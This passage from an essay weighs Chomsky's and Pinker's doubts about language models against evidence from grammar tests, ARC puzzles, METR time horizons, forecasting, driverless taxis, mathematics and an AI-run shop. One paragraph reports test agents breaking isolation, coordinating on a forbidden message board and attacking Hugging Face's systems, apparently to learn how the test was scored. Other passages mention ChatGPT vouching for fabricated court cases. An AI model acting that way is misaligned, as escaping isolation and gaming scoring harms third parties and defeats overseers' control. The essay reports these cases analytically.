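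In such tests, a model may reproduce an analysis without being able to apply it. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) give an example from an early version of ChatGPT in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. The model produced an explanation of why "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, then gave "blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly" as a similar sentence. The new sentence has the same sequence of parts of speech as Chomsky's, but it lacks the contradiction in "colorless green", because something can be both blue and glittery.

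Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, dispute Beguš's conclusion. Their group includes Dentella, Günther and Gary Marcus. They tested o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released early that year, with these results among others:

- It accepted "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. But when the researchers replaced "dog" with the invented word "glart" and added one "glarts" too many, it accepted that as well. It still did so with three extra words.
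- Asked for a sentence that breaks a rule of grammar, it produced "Who did who see?", which is an ordinary English question.
- It correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences in a list of 16, but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones.
- Of ten sentences that linguists consider partly acceptable, it put only one in that category.

The three rejections are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. One of the sentences was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, and many English speakers would probably reject it too. Murphy and colleagues had no human scores for comparison and call their samples limited. The glart sentences are stronger evidence, since a person with a pencil could work out that there is a word left over. Even so, the 2023 models erred by accepting bad sentences, whereas this one rejected all the bad sentences in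 the list and some good ones too.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that more computing power alone will not readily get past the "stubbornly resilient wall" they see here. To show this, they would have to test weaker and stronger models on the same sentences and find no improvement, but they tested only o3-mini, a small model. OpenAI had released stronger models by the time the paper appeared in December 2025.

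### Whether success refutes Chomsky

Language models may have learned English grammar, at least as measured by the probabilities they assign to sentences. If so, they started without any rules of grammar and learned them by predicting text, which many linguists had said could not be done. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi thinks this undermines virtually every strong claim linguists have made for innate grammar.

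Piantadosi also argues that a trained model is itself a theory of language. He compares it to a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. She can write a formula that covers both possibilities:

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

If the measurements fit best when α is close to 0, the theory with the square is right. She has chosen between two theories by adjusting a single number. He thinks training a network does the same with billions of numbers, and so searches an enormous space of theories. He accepts that it may take a lot more work to find out which theory the numbers encode, but he has no doubt that they encode one.

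Vafa and colleagues could not recover the law of gravity from their orbit network, which gives some reason to doubt that claim. The physicist's formula is informative because she knows what each value of α would mean. A network may instead contain many rules of thumb that together predict well, and Piantadosi and his critics disagree about whether that counts as a theory.

In *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (2023), an email interview with the sociologist Ramin Mirfakhraie, Chomsky replied that language models did not pose even a remote challenge to his work. He called their need for astronomical amounts of text a minor flaw and said the major one was that they do just as well with impossible languages as with possible ones. Evidence since then suggests that the need for text is the more serious flaw, because the gap in data is well documented and the claim about impossible languages is at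 best partly true.

Kodner and colleagues object that a scientific theory must give an explanation people can understand, and that we can learn no more about human language from language models than about bird flight from aeroplanes. They also point out that we need a theory of what people know before we can check whether a model knows it. This last point seems right. Researchers chose sentence pairs with islands and with verbs far from their subjects because linguists already knew these were interesting.

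Roni Katzir, whose experiments with Lan and Chemla found that networks struggle with rarer constructions, also wrote a reply to Piantadosi. Murphy and colleagues cite that reply for the view that a language model cannot itself be a theory of language. They also quote a related argument by Collins, who says that networks can represent anything, so whatever they do represent is arbitrary.

Futrell and Mahowald take a position between the two sides. They think that models have learned real grammatical structure, but that linguists still need concepts such as "subject" to describe it. Explaining verb agreement by listing the activity of a network's units would be like explaining a person's walk to a café by listing the movements of atoms, which might be accurate but would leave out that the person wanted coffee.

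An experiment by Ahuja and colleagues is particularly relevant to the charge that models only repeat familiar patterns. They trained networks on English-like text in which every verb came right next to its subject, so the text contained no sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Two rules fitted this text, one making the verb agree with its subject and the other making it agree with the nearest noun. The networks tended to follow the subject rule, as people do.

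Futrell and Mahowald answer the comparison with aeroplanes with an example from vision. In 2012 engineers built a network called AlexNet to label photographs. Two years later, Yamins and colleagues found that the layers of such networks correspond to successive stages of the primate visual system, although nobody had designed them to. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that an easy problem, such as sorting a list, has many solutions, but a hard problem with many constraints has few, so brains and networks may arrive at similar ones. This is a reason to look for similarities, but it doesn't guarantee that they exist. Children and networks need very different amounts of data, which suggests that some of their solutions differ.

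They also have an answer to Collins. Statisticians used to expect that a learner flexible enough to memorise its data would do badly on new cases. As engineers made networks bigger, performance on new cases at first got worse, but past a certain size it improved again, a pattern known as *double descent*. Very large networks seem able to represent almost anything, but training seems to steer them towards simple patterns. If so, what they represent isn't arbitrary. A learner also doesn't need a short list of permitted grammars, since a preference for some over others may be enough.

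Kodner and colleagues ask what such preferences are if not a form of universal grammar. But if any helpful bias counts as universal grammar, then language models have one too, and Chomsky could no longer say that they lack what children have. The disputed claim is that the human bias is specific to language. The success of finished models neither proves nor refutes that claim, but it does refute the older one that a learner could not get this far from the statistics of text without built-in grammar.

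### Having something to say

A system could have faultless grammar and still have nothing to say. Tests of grammar therefore cannot answer Pinker's objection about intentions.

Recognising intentions and having them are separate abilities, and training a model to predict text is more likely to produce the first. People write for a purpose, so a program that can work out the purpose will predict the next words better. Piantadosi mentions questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large". The answer is the trophy, but it would be the suitcase if the last word were "small". Grammar allows both, so the reader has to work out what the writer meant. By 2022, models were answering over 90 per cent of such questions correctly.

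Intentions are harder to test for. A model trained only to predict text will continue a love letter as readily as a tax form, and nothing in its training requires it to want anything from the reader. Pinker seems right about such a system. But developers now also train models to complete tasks, and a model that prompts the user for a missing password does so because it cannot continue without it. Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to something if doing so predicts its behavior well. By that standard, the model intends to get the password. Someone who thinks intentions require feelings or a life of one's own will disagree, but that objection is no longer about text prediction itself.

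### Language without thought, and thought without language

Chomsky regards language as the source of the mind's universal reach, not just a means of communication. If he is right, a machine that lacks human language will also lack much of human thought.

Evelina Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued against this view in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). Part of their evidence comes from brain scans, which show that certain areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, respond strongly when people read or listen to sentences but hardly at all when they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles.

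They also cite people with severe *aphasia*, the loss of language through brain damage. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men who could no longer use grammar to understand sentences. All three could still calculate and could solve problems with brackets, in which one calculation sits inside another. So with numbers, they could still handle structures within structures, which Chomsky considers central to language. Christopher, the man who translated from about sixteen languages but could not look after himself, shows the opposite pattern.

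These findings concern adults, so they don't show whether children need language to develop such abilities. Chomsky can also reply that the scans and aphasia tests don't measure the inner system he calls language. The structures that the three men used for arithmetic may belong to that system. But this reply makes his claim much harder to test, and it weakens the link between the inner system and the English sentences he uses as evidence against machines.

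Machines too can be good at language without being equally good at thinking. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), by Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and others, distinguishes *formal competence*, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional competence*, the ability to use the language in the world. Functional competence includes reasoning, knowing facts and understanding what other people want. The paper describes the models of the time as surprisingly strong in formal competence but uneven in functional competence, and suggests that functional competence may require extra training or separate components.

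If formal command of language is separate from thought, fluent English is poor evidence that a machine can think. People easily forget this because almost everyone they have talked to had both. But mistakes with reflexive pronouns or nested clauses are equally poor evidence that a machine cannot think. Varley's patients would have failed most of the grammar tests described here, yet they could still do sums that require careful reasoning. Testing whether a machine is flexible requires giving it unfamiliar problems, including some that have little to do with language.

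## What deployed systems have done, set against the predictions

In 2022 several of the people quoted here argued by email about whether some future version of GPT-3 could do all the intellectual work that people do. Aaronson writes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) that Pinker, Davis, Marcus and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were mostly more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 had plenty of both, so they were arguing about which would persist in later versions.

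Pinker wrote in his September 2026 letter that bets should be over "verifiable predictions", not over who persuades an audience. The table applies that standard to his claims and Chomsky's, as far as their wording allows.

| Date | Who | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Pinker | Gardeners, receptionists and cooks are safe from machines for decades | Right about gardeners and cooks for three decades, less clearly about receptionists |
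| 1997 | Pinker | No robot that puts away the dishes in the twentieth century, and probably none in the twenty-first | Right about the twentieth century, open for the twenty-first |
| 2022 | Pinker | Will larger models avoid their predecessors' silly mistakes? "Perhaps, though I doubt it" | Wrong about simple examples within a year |
| 2022 | Pinker | Nobody uses GPT-3 for email or legal briefs | A remark about the present, out of date within a year |
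| 2022 | Pinker | Driving is "years if not decades away" | Wrong for taxis in some cities, right so far for cars that can drive anywhere |
| 2023 | Pinker | "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | Depends on the measure |
| 2023 | Pinker | Machines will probably always beat people at some tasks and not at others | True so far, but no date could confirm it |
| 2023 | Chomsky and colleagues | ChatGPT "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | Contradicted by an informal trial the same day |
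| 2023 | Chomsky and colleagues | Machine learning's predictions will "always be superficial and dubious" | "Dubious" is wrong in some fields, and "superficial" has no agreed test |

### The blunders of 2022

Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 short stories to continue. In one, someone who is thirsty and has a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds that his trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had him decide to wear a bathing suit to court. Hofstadter and David Bender asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date in 2016.

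Alexander accuses Pinker of thinking further progress implausible at each stage, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In his 2022 example, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, a puzzle Marcus had found too hard for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Alexander predicted that GPT-4, GPT-5 and later models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 came out nine months after the exchange with Aaronson and could add the trophies. In 2023, Alexander says, Pinker pointed out that current models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, but models could soon do this too.

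Alexander is right about the direction of Pinker's errors, but "implausible" is too strong a word for "Perhaps, though I doubt it". Pinker could also say that later models may have been trained on these famous examples and their correct answers, though that would not explain why they improved so much on unpublished questions.

A better reply for Pinker is that the later models differed in more than size. Developers trained them to follow instructions, then to reason at length before answering, and gave them tools such as a search engine. If he was doubting that size alone would be enough, comparing GPT-3 with a 2026 model doesn't test his view, but it does test the engineering claim in its usual form, because people now count all these additions as current methods.

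Whether Pinker was right to doubt exponential improvement depends on how improvement is measured. The best models' scores on the Epoch index have risen by a roughly constant number of points a year since 2024, which is linear growth. But the length of the tasks these models can complete has doubled every few months, which is exponential growth.

In his letter, Pinker reportedly concedes that he underestimated the models, and according to IT之家, he also did not expect companies to release their products so recklessly. He can admit both without changing his view of what intelligence is. Hofstadter went further, saying in 2023 that the new models had shaken his beliefs about how far machines were from human thought.

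### Email and legal briefs

Pinker was probably right at the time when he said that nobody used GPT-3 for email or legal briefs, but ChatGPT appeared five months later. Chatterji and colleagues estimated in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that it had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, and that writing was its most common use at work. About two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user had supplied, rather than to write new text.

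Lawyers also began to use ChatGPT, sometimes with bad results. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court cases involving similar fabrications had grown to several hundred entries by the end of 2025.

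These cases don't give an error rate, because nobody keeps a database of the accurate briefs that chatbots helped to write, but they do show an unusual kind of error. A trainee who can't remember a precedent will normally leave a gap or look it up, whereas the chatbot invented a plausible name, court and date. A lawyer therefore has to check everything, including the parts that look most professional.

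### Weather forecasts without the laws of physics

Chomsky and colleagues said that the predictions of machine learning in general would always be superficial and dubious. Weather forecasting is a fair test of this claim because meteorologists score every forecast against what happens. It also resembles their example of a program that predicts the motion of bodies without Newton's laws.

Traditional forecasts come from programs that solve the equations for moving air, heat and moisture. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GraphCast, a network with no such equations built in. They trained it on 39 years of records to predict the weather six hours ahead, then fed its predictions back in to forecast further. It beat the leading traditional system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In February 2025 the European Centre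 for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that traditional system, put its own learned model into daily use alongside it.

So "dubious" was wrong, at least here. A defender of the essay can still reply that GraphCast learned from data that physicists' understanding had helped to produce, since observations of the atmosphere are patchy and meteorologists fill the gaps using a program based on the equations. GraphCast would also probably be of little use for predicting the weather on another planet, where the equations would still hold. If that is what "superficial" means, the word may be right, but it is strange to call a method pseudoscience when it predicts better than a deeper one.

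### Taxis without drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, two years before Pinker said self-driving cars were years or decades away. By the end of 2025 it operated in parts of five American metropolitan areas and had provided more than 14 million passenger trips that year. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for Waymo, compared crashes in its first 56.7 million driverless miles with the number expected for human drivers in the same places. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

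Waymo's cars had trouble with a less familiar situation on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights. The cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended the service. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them.

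Human drivers also had trouble that evening, but they didn't need to call anyone. The cars had a rule for a single dark traffic light but no good way to detect that lights were out across the city. The argument about flexibility predicts this sort of failure, although engineers can correct it once they have seen it.

Driverless taxis fit Pinker's general view better than his forecast. They have detailed maps of the cities they serve and several kinds of sensor, and no one expects them to do unrelated tasks such as looking after a baby. Their success shows that he was too pessimistic about one specialized gadget, but it is little evidence that a general system is on the way.

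### Puzzles designed to be new

A direct test of flexibility has to contain problems that nobody could have prepared for. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed one in 2019 called ARC (now ARC-AGI). He argued that intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill at a particular task is a poor sign of it, he said, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data.

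Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains closed green outlines, and the second is the same but with yellow inside the outlines. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The test needs no language and almost no knowledge.

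For five years these puzzles were among the sceptics' best evidence. GPT-3 solved none of them, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, solved about 5 per cent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7 per cent on a limited budget, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation.

OpenAI trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, so the model had already seen the format, whereas people who take the test have usually had no practice. But the test puzzles had different rules, so practice could teach the model only how such puzzles work in general. The extra computation used for the higher score matters more than the practice under Chollet's definition of intelligence, because a system that needs 172 times the computation to gain another 12 points is not acquiring the skill efficiently.

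The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, published a harder set of puzzles in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the best models solved a few per cent. By December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31 per cent by itself and 54 per cent inside a program by the company Poetiq. The program makes the model propose a solution, check it against the examples and revise it, which raised the cost per puzzle from about 80 cents to about $31. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54 per cent without Poetiq's program.

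A single model can therefore have two very different scores, depending on the program around it. The lower score is the better measure of whether a language model reasons flexibly. An engineer can reasonably use the higher one, since the program adds no knowledge of the puzzles and mostly calls the same model again. The rise within each set counts strongly against the claim that current methods are stuck on novel problems. It would count more strongly if the models had not needed so much more computation than a person solving the same puzzle.

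### How long a task can be

ARC puzzles take minutes, but most useful work takes longer, so errors can accumulate. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it has a 37 per cent chance of finishing 100 steps.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a model's *time horizon*. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for its own Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR has since warned that its tasks are too short to measure anything above 16 hours reliably.

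A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of the 12-hour tasks. Tasks that people rely on call for a higher success rate, and the horizon at that rate is much shorter. The philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's earlier data fit fairly well with the assumption that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. On that assumption, a model's horizon for 80 per cent success is about a third of its horizon for 50 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should be 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. On the same assumption, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

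This is why a system can be impressive in a demonstration and still need supervision at work. But on Ord's assumption, if the 50 per cent horizon doubles, the 99 per cent horizon doubles too. Unreliability on tasks of a given length is therefore not a fixed property of the method.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) carried out a long task that nobody had asked for. During a test of their hacking skills, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not meant to have. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

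The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that such systems are not acting by themselves, because people encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. That seems a fair judgement about blame. The agents were trained to hack, and OpenAI had set them to do it. But they found a plan for working together that no one had given them. Their cooperation is compatible with Pinker's view that goals come from outside a system, since they were still pursuing a score. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that such systems can only do what somebody has prepared them for.

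### Mathematics, and who checks it

Mathematics is a good place to look for new thought, because a proof that nobody has found before can't be copied from the training text. But claims of new proofs are easy to exaggerate. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out that the model had found existing papers with solutions he hadn't known about, which made it a useful literature search but not new mathematics.

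Some results have been checked independently. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the contest's coordinators marked the answers of a version of Google's Gemini and gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI claimed the same score for one of its models, but it had recruited the former medallists who marked the answers. In January 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, reported that AI tools had solved one of Paul Erdős's problems more or less autonomously, and that no one could find an earlier solution in the literature. The problem was not among the hardest Erdős posed.

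Alexander goes much further and tells Pinker that an internal OpenAI model "recently solved Navier-Stokes". The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Institute's rules require that a proof be published and that mathematicians come to accept it over the next two years. Until something like that happens, the solution is OpenAI's claim and not an established result.

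In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A Lean proof is excellent evidence that the conclusion follows, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

If even a modest share of these results hold up, it is no longer plausible that language models only rearrange what they have read. Pinker can answer that mathematics suits machines unusually well. A program can easily check a proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from every failure. Nobody can check a legal strategy or a way of calming a child that easily. Success in mathematics therefore shows that current methods can produce new ideas where checking is easy, but not how far they can do so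 elsewhere.

### Running a shop

Running an ordinary business is a hard test because nobody defines the problem in advance. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, in an experiment called *Project Vend*. The model could search the web for suppliers, set prices and write to customers. It found unusual goods when people asked for them, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop ended the month with less money than it started with.

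With newer models and better tools, the AI-run shop mostly made a profit later that year. But when Wall Street Journal reporters tried a version in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock. Hardly any human shop assistants would agree to do that, even though most could not prove a theorem.

Alexander accepts that today's systems are uneven in this way but expects the weak skills to catch up. The shop's improvement within a year is some evidence for this. Its remaining weakness may be harder to fix, because developers train models to be helpful and a shopkeeper sometimes has to refuse. Pinker might say the shop needs a different mechanism with a different goal. An engineer would probably try more training first, and either could be right.

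### What researchers expect

In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. This is the best-known evidence that specialists agree with the engineering claim. The 475 respondents were mostly academics and answered before most of the results above. They were judging whether scaling would be enough, not whether researchers would find what was missing.

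In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked a larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey one year earlier. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is presumably made of tasks, so the 69-year difference suggests that the researchers had no settled view. Such surveys show that opinion is divided and that it moved quickly, but they are poor evidence about what will happen.

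Pinker opens his November 2026 essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He notes that they called 2027 the most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away when he wrote. In the passage he quotes, however, the killing happens in mid-2030. Alexander and his coauthors guessed that AI would become powerful enough to start such a sequence in 2027, and they said that their median dates were somewhat later.

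Pinker also cites Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. Survival would be only weak evidence against these estimates, since even the highest leaves a two-in-three chance of it. The Los Angeles Times article quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who says that such forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. The same objection applies to Pinker's statement that machines will probably always be worse than people at some things. Alexander also made a much more modest prediction, that the next models would stop making their predecessors' mistakes, which was clearly testable and turned out to be correct.

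### Performance and mechanism

The melodramatic scenarios and the test scores have encouraged people to describe these systems in human terms. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, complains that words like "thinking" and "understanding" are "glibly applied to very un-human-like computer processing". No test score can refute her objection, because scores measure performance and she is objecting to claims about how the systems work.

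Scores can count against the engineering claim, though. A system that solves puzzles it has not seen is to that extent flexible, however it works inside. Mistakes are more informative about the scientific claim. A person who could win a gold medal in mathematics would not give away the contents of a shop, and a driver who can cross San Francisco safely does not usually stop because the traffic lights are out. When a machine has only some of the abilities that go together in people, it is probably not producing them as people do. This mismatch was already present in GPT-3 and persisted in systems that could do far more.
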